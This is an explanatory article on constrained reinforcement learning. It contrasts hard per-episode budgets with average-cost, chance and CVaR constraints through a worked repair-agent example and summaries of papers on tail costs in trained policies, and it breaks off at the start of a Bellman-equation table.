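# Hard Budgets and Average-Case Performance Targets in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

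## Decision problems with a spending limit and a performance target

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can while staying within limits. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the reward, a number that the designer assigns to outcomes. Many practical problems are hard to express as one number. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of a robot that must maintain a certain success rate at its task while running cheaply and smoothly. It is easier to choose one of these quantities to maximise and set limits on the others.

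Some limits apply to resources the agent uses, such as money, energy, or the tokens (fragments of words) that a language model processes. Whoever pays for these may insist that no single run goes over the budget. A required success rate of 90%, by contrast, only has meaning over many runs, because each run either succeeds or fails, partly by luck.

### States, actions, policies and costs

An agent is trying to repair a fault. It can make a cheap attempt, which costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4, or a strong attempt, which costs 3 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Attempts are independent, and the agent sees immediately whether each one worked. It stops when the fault is repaired, but it may also give up before then.

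At each step the agent is in a *state* (here "faulty" or "repaired") and picks an *action* (cheap, strong, give up). The action leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A problem with this structure is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Each step also has a *reward*, which is 1 if the step repairs the fault and 0 otherwise, and a *cost*, which is the price of the attempt. An *episode* is one complete run of the task. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the cost of an episode is the sum of the costs of its steps.

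A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The same policy can, by chance, produce different returns and costs in different episodes, so policies are usually compared by their expected return and expected cost, which are averages over all the episodes a policy could produce. In the repair problem, the expected return is the success rate.

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds a limit on cost. In its standard form the problem is to find the policy π that solves

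$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d ,$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ the cost, $H$ the last step and $d$ the limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over the episodes that π produces. Most papers, including the survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also multiply the terms at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor γ below 1, so that later rewards and costs count for less. The repair problem has no use for discounting, since a unit of money spent on the fourth attempt is still a unit of money. A problem with several limits has one such inequality for each. A policy that satisfies all of them is feasible, and so is a problem for which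 at least one such policy exists.

The same form can also express a minimum. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require an expected "utility" of at least $b$, where $b$ lies between 0 and 1. If the utility is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one, $b = 0.9$ sets a performance target of a 90% success rate. Assigning a cost of 1 to each failed episode and setting $d = 0.1$ gives the same target.

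The usual citation for the CMDP is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, but the problem is much older. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under constraints on how often the process visits each state-action pair, and this two-page note only removed a restriction from an existing solution. Much of the later work came from telecommunications. Altman's survey chapter *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, where each type of traffic has its own bounds on delay, lost data and throughput. Limiting an average makes sense in such a network because it carries a lot of traffic and a single late packet does little harm.

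In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always among the best, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a small example in which only the first step counts. Suppose that three quarters of episodes start on the left and one quarter on the right. Starting on the right earns +1 of the main reward and +1 of a second reward. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 of the main reward but −1 of the second. The constraint is that the second reward must average at least zero. Always moving breaks the constraint, because the second reward then averages −0.5. Always staying satisfies it, with an average main reward of 0.25. If the agent moves with probability one third, the second reward averages zero and the main reward averages 0.5, twice that of the best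 deterministic policy. Randomising helps here only because the constraint applies to the average, which lets gains in some episodes offset losses in others.

### What "hard" and "soft" mean

Papers on constrained reinforcement learning use the words "hard" and "soft" all the time, and they don't agree on what the words mean.

One usage, common in inverse constrained reinforcement learning, defines a hard constraint by the size of its limit. This field tries to infer an expert's constraints from the expert's behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard if the limit $d$ equals the lowest cost that any episode can have, which is usually zero, and soft if $d$ is higher. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction.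 Because costs are never negative, an average cost of zero means that episodes with a positive cost have probability zero. This definition suits collisions, where the goal is to have none, but it suits a spending budget badly, because a repair agent with a spending limit of zero can never attempt anything. One can get around this by redefining the cost: an episode has a cost of 1 if it spends more than 4 and a cost of 0 otherwise. Setting the limit on this new cost to zero then means that no episode may spend more than 4.

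Researchers in robotics and control theory tend to reserve "hard" for conditions that must hold at every moment. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, train controllers for simulated quadrotors and aircraft. Their soft constraint limits the expected total cost of a run, while their hard constraint requires a safety condition at every step. They note that even the best policy under the soft constraint can produce individual runs that violate the condition. The two constraints differ in two ways: the hard one applies to single steps rather than totals, and it must hold always rather than on average. De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*, separate these differences. The power that renewable generators can supply limits consumption at one instant, while a maintenance budget limits a total over a long period. Either limit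 could be required to hold always or only on average, and the survey by Wachi and colleagues has formulations for all four combinations. A repair budget of 4, for example, can be hard without any limit on the price of a single attempt.

Some soft constraints set no limit and instead penalise violations. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers both hard and soft versions of a problem in which a heat pump heats a building. In the hard version, the room temperature must stay within its comfort bounds at every step, with probability one. In the soft version, the controller minimises energy use plus a weight times the violation, so the amount of discomfort depends on the weight. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a routing policy for AI agents with a penalty of this kind and imposing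 the strict budget only when the agents run.

The confusion is worst in the theory of learning, where "hard" and "soft" describe a whole sequence of policies. Suppose an algorithm uses a new policy in each episode, and the policies' success rates alternate between 0.85 and 0.95 against a target of 0.90. Zhou and colleagues define soft violation as the sum of the shortfalls minus the surpluses, which is zero after 100 episodes. Their hard violation counts only the shortfalls, which add up to 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. But *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) uses "soft" for a sum of shortfalls only, and keeps "hard" for algorithms that satisfy the constraints in every round with high probability. Two papers from the same year therefore give the same kind of measure opposite labels. Kuang (2020), in *Sample Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, uses another definition, in which learning stops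 at the first violation and a single budget covers the expected costs of all episodes together. All of these definitions, except possibly Kuang's stopping rule, constrain the expected result of a policy, so a policy with a success rate of 0.95 has no shortfall even though it fails in one episode out of twenty.

The sense used from here on is that of de Nijs and colleagues, for whom a constraint is hard if it must hold even in the worst case and soft if it need only hold in expectation. A *hard budget* $B$ is therefore a limit on spending that must hold in every episode:

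$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\le B\Big]=1 .$$

A limit on the average is an *expectation constraint*, a clearer name than "soft". Some formulations fall between this and a hard limit. For example, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) allows a small probability of overspending, separately for each budget size.

Whether a budget applies to the average cost or to each episode can change which action is best. An example in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) has a budget of 0.5 and two actions. The first always costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The second costs either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and leads to a reward of 0.8. Both cost 0.5 on average, so the second action is better under an expectation constraint. If an episode must stop once its own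 costs exceed the budget, the second action yields its reward only half the time, for an average of 0.4, and the first action is better. An algorithm that constrains only the average will still choose the second, however long it trains. This matters in practice because the best-known general-purpose methods constrain an expectation. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) discusses several of them, including constrained policy optimisation, which enforces limits approximately at every policy update, and Lagrangian methods, which add an adjustable penalty for violations.

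Meeting a constraint on average is often good enough. De Nijs and colleagues mention online advertising, where a budget is in principle hard, but the process repeats so many times that meeting it on average can be quite reasonable. In maintenance, several major defects at once may be so unlikely that planning for them makes the plan far too cautious. They also note that designers use constraints to secure a minimum level of performance on secondary objectives, and it makes sense to treat these constraints as averages, like the main objective. Expectation constraints are also much easier to plan for than hard ones.

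### The repair problem under a hard budget

With a hard budget, the repair problem is small enough to solve by hand. The agent stops at the first success, so the only news it can receive while still at work is that everything has failed so far. A deterministic policy is then just a list of attempts to make in order. (Choosing at random between lists gives an average of their success rates, which can't beat the best list.) A list with $m$ cheap and $n$ strong attempts costs at most $m + 3n$, and it fails only if every attempt fails, so

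$$\text{success rate} = 1 - 0.6^{m}\times 0.2^{n},\qquad m+3n\le B .$$

Three cheap attempts cost as much as one strong attempt, but the chance that all three fail is 0.6³ = 0.216, compared with 0.2 for the strong attempt. The best list therefore contains as many strong attempts as the budget allows and uses what is left for cheap ones. The order does not affect the success rate, but putting the cheap attempts first lowers the average cost because the agent often succeeds before it needs a strong one.

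| Hard budget | Best list of attempts | Success rate | Mean cost | Success rate with cheap attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | cheap, cheap | 0.64 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| 3 | strong | 0.80 | 3.00 | 0.784 |
| 4 | cheap, strong | 0.88 | 2.80 | 0.8704 |
| 5 | cheap, cheap, strong | 0.928 | 2.68 | 0.922 |
| 6 | strong, strong | 0.96 | 3.60 | 0.953 |

The mean cost falls from 3.00 to 2.68 as the budget grows from 3 to 5, because each extra cheap attempt at the front of the list makes the agent less likely to need the strong one.

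At a budget of 4 there are two serious candidates, and neither ever spends more than 4. "Cheap, then strong" succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88 and costs 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8 on average. Four cheap attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.8704 and cost 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 2.176 on average. The first has the higher success rate, by less than one percentage point, but it costs 0.624 more per episode for 0.0096 more repairs, or 65 units of money for each additional repair. Someone who needed a success rate of 87% and otherwise wanted to save money would prefer the four cheap attempts. The hard budget does not affect this choice, because it limits only worst-case spending and does not reward leaving money unspent.

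Suppose the owner of the machine also sets a performance target of 90%. The table shows that a budget of 5 is enough to meet this target, but no policy can meet it with a budget of 4. The agent can stay within its budget in every episode, however unlucky, by checking the price of the next attempt and declining when the remaining money won't cover it. But no finite budget can guarantee a repair in every episode, because the probability that every attempt fails, $0.6^m \times 0.2^n$, shrinks as the list grows but never reaches zero.

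Checking the performance target also requires knowing the success probabilities, which checking the spending limit does not. If cheap attempts actually succeeded with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4, an agent following "cheap, then strong" would still never spend more than 4, but its success rate would drop from 0.88 to 0.86.

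## What a constraint on an average allows

An agent that keeps making cheap attempts until one works will eventually repair every fault. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, so the agent needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average, which gives a mean cost of 2.5, well within a limit of 4. But the first four attempts all fail with probability 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, so about 13% of episodes cost more than 4, and a few cost far more. If the limit applies only to the average, this policy beats any policy that a hard budget of 4 allows. It repairs every fault, while "cheap, then strong" repairs 88%, and its mean cost is lower (2.5 against 2.8). Whether the owner of the machine should accept it depends on what the limit is for.

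### Five kinds of limit

The table lists five constraints on a random cost, all with the same limit $B$. It shows which of them are satisfied by the agent that makes low-cost attempts until it succeeds, with $B = 4$. Here $C_t$ is the cost of an episode up to and including step $t$, and $C$ is the cost of the whole episode.

| Constraint | Formula | Cheap attempts until success, $B=4$ |
|---|---|---|
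| Expectation | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le B$ | holds: the mean is 2.5 |
| Chance, with tolerance δ | $\mathbb{P}[C>B]\le\delta$ | fails for δ = 0.1: the probability is 0.13 |
| CVaR, for the worst fraction α | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)\le B$ | fails for α = 0.1: the value is 6.94 |
| Almost-sure | $\mathbb{P}[C\le B]=1$ | fails |
| Anytime | $\mathbb{P}[C_t\le B\text{ for all }t]=1$ | fails |

A hard budget is an almost-sure constraint on spending. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describes expectation, chance and almost-sure constraints and gives each an anytime version, which applies the limit to the running total after every step. The last row of the table is the anytime version of the almost-sure constraint.

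CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst given fraction of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the smallest cost that at least a fraction $u$ of episodes stay within. For the repair agent, the worst tenth consists of the 7.776% of episodes that cost more than 5, which cost 7.5 on average, and another 2.224% that cost exactly 5. Together they average 6.94.

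If costs are never negative, the anytime and almost-sure constraints are the same, because a running total that never falls can't exceed $B$ partway and end below it. If costs can be negative, the two constraints can differ. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) uses negative costs to model refuelling. Suppose that a car with a 40-litre tank must burn 50 litres to reach a filling station, where it would take on 30. Its final total would be 20, which is within the limit, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

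For the other implications, assume again that costs are never negative. An almost-sure constraint implies the CVaR constraint, because if every episode costs at most $B$, the worst episodes also average at most $B$. The reverse is not true. If 99% of episodes cost 3 and 1% cost 10, the worst tenth averages (0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 10)/0.1 = 3.7, which is within a limit of 4 even though 1% of episodes exceed it.

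The CVaR constraint implies the expectation constraint, because the worst tenth of episodes have at least as high an average cost as all episodes together. It also implies the chance constraint with δ = α, because if at least a tenth of episodes cost more than $B$, all of the worst tenth do, and their average exceeds $B$ too. The repair agent satisfies the expectation constraint but violates the other two. A policy that costs nothing in 95% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 5% satisfies the chance constraint with δ = 0.1, but its mean cost of 50 violates the expectation constraint and its worst-tenth average of 500 violates the CVaR constraint. So neither the expectation constraint nor the chance constraint implies the other, and neither implies the CVaR constraint.

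An expectation constraint can still imply a chance constraint if it limits a different cost. Wachi and colleagues give the usual construction for a robot that must stay out of unsafe states. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number to 0.05 also limits the probability to 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, with a suitable cost, the expectation constraint implies the chance constraint but is not equivalent to it. A robot that enters an unsafe area with probability 0.04 and then spends ten steps there satisfies the chance constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.4, eight times the limit. For spending, charging 1 for each episode over $B$, as before, makes the two constraints equivalent. McMahan does this by adding the running total to the state.

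### How little a mean says about single episodes

Markov's inequality gives the most that one can conclude from a mean alone. For a cost that is never negative and any amount $a>0$,

$$\mathbb{P}[C\ge a]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a},$$

because the episodes that cost at least $a$ contribute at least $a$ times their probability to the mean. A mean of 2.5 therefore guarantees only that at most half of the episodes cost 5 or more. For the repair agent the true share is 13%, but a policy that costs 0 or 5 with equal probability has the same mean and reaches the bound exactly. The same reasoning applies to the worst fraction of episodes: $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)\le\mathbb{E}[C]/\alpha$, so the worst tenth can cost up to ten times the mean.

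Lowering the limit on the mean can turn an expectation constraint into a chance constraint, but it performs far worse than limiting each episode. Markov's inequality guarantees that at most 5% of episodes cost more than 4 if the mean cost is at most 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. In the repair problem, each kind of attempt yields at most 0.4 expected repairs per unit of money, so an agent with a mean cost of 0.2 can repair at most 8% of faults. Under a hard budget of 4, the agent repairs 88% of faults and never overspends.

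*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares two policies in a small example. At each step the agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average damage is limited to 5, that policy is still optimal, but so is one that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but the random policy causes no damage in a sixth of its episodes and more than 5 units in (5/6)⁶, or about a third, of them. An expectation constraint allows both policies and gives the agent no reason to prefer the less variable one.

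McMahan and Zhu show that lowering the limit on the mean cost can fail even when good policies exist. In their example, an episode has two steps. The first costs either $B$ or nothing, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second, the agent can accept a cost of $B$ for a large reward or decline. An agent that remembers the first cost can decline unless that cost was zero, so its total cost never exceeds $B$ and it gets the reward half the time. An agent without this memory can decide by tossing a coin. It gets the reward just as often and has the same mean cost of $B$, but a quarter of its episodes cost $2B$. Lowering the limit on the mean to $B/2$ prevents these overruns only by ruling out the reward entirely, since the first step already costs $B/2$ on average. The overruns can be made as large as desired by making the first cost rarer and larger while keeping its mean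 the same.

A chance constraint has a different weakness, which is that it limits how often an episode goes over budget but not by how much. Once an episode is over budget, further spending has no effect on whether the constraint is met. With a tolerance of 13%, the repair agent may therefore keep trying indefinitely after its fourth failure.

### What the average runs over

In practice, the average often covers different tasks as well as luck within a single task. Suppose that half of all faults are easy, so that each attempt works with probability 0.8, and half are hard, with probability 0.2. Trying until success then takes an average of 1.25 attempts for an easy fault and 5 for a hard one. The overall mean of 3.125 is within a limit of 4, although hard faults exceed the limit on average and 41% of them take more than 4 attempts. If the share of hard faults rises to 80%, the mean becomes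 4.25 and the same policy breaks the constraint. Average success rates also depend on the mix of tasks. A policy that solves every easy task and 80% of the hard ones meets a 90% target only if at least half of the tasks are easy.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* gives an example with two equally likely contexts, A and B, in which a planner may break a limit in at most 5% of cases. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 and never breaks a limit in A, but breaks one in 10% of cases in B. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit. If the 5% applies to the average over contexts, the best choice is the cautious plan in both, which earns 0.80 with every violation in B. If it applies to each context separately, the planner must defer in B, and the mean reward falls to 0.55. In the paper's tests on five scenarios in a wargame simulator, one method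 that constrained the average could meet its budget and still break a limit in a single scenario at almost four times the allowed rate.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the same effect "safety compensation". They train language models to be helpful while keeping the average harmfulness score at or below zero. Since scores can be negative, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Two answers with scores of −10 and +5 average −2.5, which satisfies the constraint although the second answer is unsafe. The problem is worse than with money because Markov's inequality no longer applies, so the mean puts no limit on the share of unsafe answers. In one experiment, the starting model's average score was already below zero, yet nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the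 average constraint did not make it safer. When Peng and colleagues instead penalised the average of $\max(C,0)$, so that very safe answers could no longer offset unsafe ones, the number of unsafe answers fell.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) explains the difference between average and per-example constraints through multipliers, the weights that a training method puts on violations. An average constraint has a single multiplier for all training examples, even though some may need a larger one than others, while a constraint on every example gives each example its own multiplier.

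An average can also cover different budgets. If an agent stays within a budget of 40 in every episode but within a budget of 4 in only 80% of episodes, its average compliance over the two is 90%, but someone who always gives it a budget of 4 gets only 80%. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* avoids this by using a separate constraint for each budget. Each constraint still averages over tasks, though, and the paper notes that a strict budget in deployment still needs a cut-off.

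Finally, the average may run over a random choice between policies. If the limit on the mean is 2, an operator can meet it by choosing "cheap attempts until success" with probability 0.8 and giving up at once otherwise, for a mean of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. The average cost over many episodes will approach 2 if the operator draws a policy for each episode. If the operator draws only once, at the start, the expected cost is still 2, but with probability 0.8 every episode will use the policy with a mean cost of 2.5.

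### Ten thousand repairs from one purse

A constraint on average cost works best when many independent tasks share a budget and the cost of any single task doesn't matter. The cost of making low-cost attempts until one succeeds has a standard deviation of √0.6/0.4, or about 1.94. The mean over $N$ independent tasks has a standard deviation of $1.94/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.02 for 10,000 tasks. A pooled limit of 2.6 per task, or 26,000 in total, is then about five standard deviations above the expected cost, and the probability of exceeding it is less than one in a million. At the same limit per task, the probability is about 5% with 1,000 tasks and 28% with 100.

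With a separate hard budget of 4 for each task, the agent fails to repair 12% of the machines. With the shared budget, it almost certainly repairs all of them and spends less, because money left over from lucky tasks can go to unlucky ones.

The calculation assumes that the success probability is 0.4 and that the costs of different tasks are independent. If the probability is 0.38 instead, the expected cost rises to 2.63 and the 10,000 tasks exceed their limit about 94% of the time. Running more tasks raises that percentage. If a bad batch of spare parts, for example, gives the costs of any two tasks a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the mean rises from 0.02 to 0.19, and the limit of 2.6 is only half a standard deviation above the expected cost.

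A shared limit can also apply at each step, not just to the total. *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) considers $N$ independent copies of the same decision problem that share one or more budgets at every step. Every copy always has an action that uses no budget, so the controller can stay within the budgets by leaving some copies idle. As the title indicates, the shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

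Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, make a stronger claim for averages. They study a service that sends each query to one of several language models while new models keep appearing. Their algorithm must keep the expected average cost per query at or below $b+o(1)$, where $o(1)$ vanishes as the number of queries $T$ grows. They write that, for a near-optimal algorithm, this requirement is "asymptotically equivalent to a hard constraint", because the algorithm estimates each model's quality and cost from samples, and the errors in both shrink at the same rate. The expected overspending is therefore at most of the same order as the regret, the total reward lost compared with an ideal choice of models. They prove that the regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

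When all queries share a budget, the claim is right about the average. Total overspending of order $T^{2/3}$ is of order $T^{-1/3}$ per query, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. The actual total also varies around its expected value, but only by order $\sqrt{T}$, because Li and Li assume that the cost of each query lies between fixed bounds. An operator who holds back a reserve somewhat larger than $T^{2/3}$ will very probably not run out, and the reserve becomes a negligible share of the budget.

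The total overspending need not go to zero, though. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $T^{2/3}$ grows from about 460 for 10,000 queries to 10,000 for a million. Even an agent with nothing left to learn can overspend if there is no reserve. If 10,000 repairs share a budget of exactly 25,000, their expected total cost, they exceed it about half the time, by around 150 on average when they do. So an average limit with no margin does not become a hard limit on the total, however many tasks there are.

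The equivalence fails completely for a limit on each task. Li and Li do not claim it there, since their budget is a long-run one, but a reader who has a budget per query could easily take "hard constraint" to mean a limit on each query. The share of repairs that cost more than 4 is 13% whether there are ten tasks or ten million. More tasks even make it more likely that extreme cases will occur. Among 10,000 repairs, on average one costs more than 18.

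### Costly tails in trained policies

The repair agent's cost distribution has a fairly mild tail, since each further unit of cost is 40% less likely than the one before. Trained policies can have much worse tails. Tetteh and Fleming measured this with simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of test tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards, and each step in which it breaks a safety rule adds to the cost. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is at most 25.

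Tetteh and Fleming tested five algorithms that constrain the expected cost: three Lagrangian methods (SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian), constrained policy optimisation (CPO), and FOCOPS, which is similar to CPO. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. The worst-decile cost is the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes, averaged again over training runs.

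| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-decile cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
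| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The worst-decile cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But in eight of the nine rows the mean was over budget too, so the algorithms in those rows failed to meet even the constraint they were trained on. Only CPO was within budget on average but over it in the worst decile, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst-decile cost of 139. The worst tenth of its episodes accounted for 13.9 of the 19, and the other nine tenths averaged less than 6. CPO also earned little reward.

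In a more extreme case from a later comparison, a policy on the PointPush1 task had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-decile cost of 204. The worst-decile cost can't exceed ten times the mean, so the figures must be affected by rounding, and practically all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail under control on PointGoal1 with four families of stronger constraints:

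- Feasibility gating learns to predict whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Where it can, training maximises reward, and elsewhere training concentrates on safety.
- Budget as state shows the policy the unspent fraction of its budget and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is overdrawn.
- A tail-driven Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier according to the most expensive recent episodes and not the average.
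- A quantile-CVaR critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost for each state and action, and penalises its upper end.

None of them worked. As the constraints became stronger, return fell towards zero while the worst-decile cost stayed above about 130. None of the 17 configurations with comparable measurements, including an unconstrained reference, was tail-safe. The last two families also failed on PointButton1, where the worst-decile cost stayed between 200 and 420.

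The failure of budget as state does not show that hard budgets fail, because in this version the remaining budget only changes what the policy observes and what reward it gets. The robot can still incur costs after the budget runs out, for example by drifting into a hazard. The repair agent, by contrast, knows the cost of an attempt beforehand and can decline to make it.

The results for locomotion were much better. In these tasks a simulated animal or walker must move forward, and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile-CVaR penalty with exploration that favours promising but uncertain actions. It was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five on Walker2d, where the remaining run reached 28.3. On HalfCheetah it had a return of 2,868 and no cost, while SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost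 of 308 and a worst-decile cost of 597.

However, a variant of OQ-SAC that penalised only the mean was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where it was tested, so attention to the tail did not make the difference. On Hopper, the variant also had a higher return than the full method. Training with a lower limit on the mean also worked in some cases. SAC-Lagrangian with a limit of 10 was tail-safe on HalfCheetah, though its return was only 1,693, and PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 5 was tail-safe on Hopper. These two results come from one training run each. None of the three methods was tail-safe on the four navigation tasks in the same comparison, where worst-decile costs ranged from 76 to 475.

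Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all of its HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of those on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and rewarding. To look at this within one task, they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst-decile cost |
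|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail mostly got worse with more hazards, but the case with two hazards was an exception. It is also a real example of a policy that satisfies a chance constraint but fails the CVaR constraint. Only 6% of its episodes went over budget, but they exceeded it by so much that the worst tenth of episodes averaged more than four times the budget.

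The explanation is tentative because every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task and every task without one was a navigation task, so some other difference between the two groups could be the cause. The hazard comparison used one training run per setting and found no safe setting. Most of the other results come from three runs, and each worst-decile figure comes from ten episodes per run. The evaluation also used each policy's average action instead of sampling one, so it doesn't measure the tail of a policy that samples its actions in deployment. The gap between a budget of 25 and tails in the hundreds is too large for sampling error to explain, but the finding that navigation tails are hard to control applies only to the methods and settings that Tetteh and Fleming tried.

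## Recording the remaining budget in the state

With 3 units of money left, the repair agent should make a strong attempt. With 2 units left, it can't pay for one and should make a cheap attempt. The machine is faulty in both cases, so a policy that sees only the task state can't tell them apart and has to choose the same action, or the same mix of actions, in both.

Under a hard budget, a policy that looks only at the task state can't safely repair the machine. If it ever attempts a repair when the machine is faulty, it may try again after every failure, and a long enough run of failures can exceed any budget. The only safe choice is to give up at once, which repairs nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* makes the same point about the agent that collects both reward and damage by going left. Without a memory of past damage, the agent can be sure of staying within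 the damage limit only if it always goes right, which earns nothing. Expectation constraints don't have this problem, because under them some policy that looks only at the task state is as good as any policy with a memory.

In the repair problem, counting steps would be enough, because an agent that follows a fixed list of attempts can work out its spending from the number of attempts so far. But if the amount spent on each action is random, the step number doesn't determine the total. With the two actions from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, the best choice depends on the remaining budget. An agent with 0.5 left should take the action that always spends 0.5. An agent with 1 left should take the other action, which spends 0 or 1 and earns more, because its budget covers either outcome.

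### From a limit on the total to a condition at each step

The remedy is to let the policy observe the remaining budget $b$, which starts at $B$ and falls by the cost of each step:

$$b_0=B,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t-c_t .$$

The task state and the remaining budget together form the augmented state $(s_t,b_t)$. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within $B$ exactly when every partial total does:

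$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}c_t\le B\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b_t\ge 0\ \text{ for every } t .$$

This replaces one condition on the whole episode with a condition at each step. The agent needs only $b_t$ to check the condition, and only $b_t$ and the latest cost to compute the next value. With $b_t$ added to the state, the problem is therefore an MDP again. The condition $b_t\ge 0$ divides the augmented states into permitted and forbidden ones. A designer can enforce it by giving the forbidden states a reward of minus infinity, or by removing the actions that could lead to them. Either way, no separate constraint remains, so any method for ordinary MDPs applies.

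For the repair problem, let $V(b)$ be the best achievable success rate with $b$ units left. Then $V(0)=0$, and for larger budgets

$$V(b)=\max\{\,0.4+0.6\,V(b-1),\ \ 0.8+0.2\,V(b-3)\,\},$$

where the agent can choose the strong attempt only if $b\ge 3$. An equation of this kind, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, is a Bellman equation. Working upwards from $b=0$ gives:

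| Units left | Success rate if the next attempt is cheap | Success rate if the next attempt is strong | Best next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
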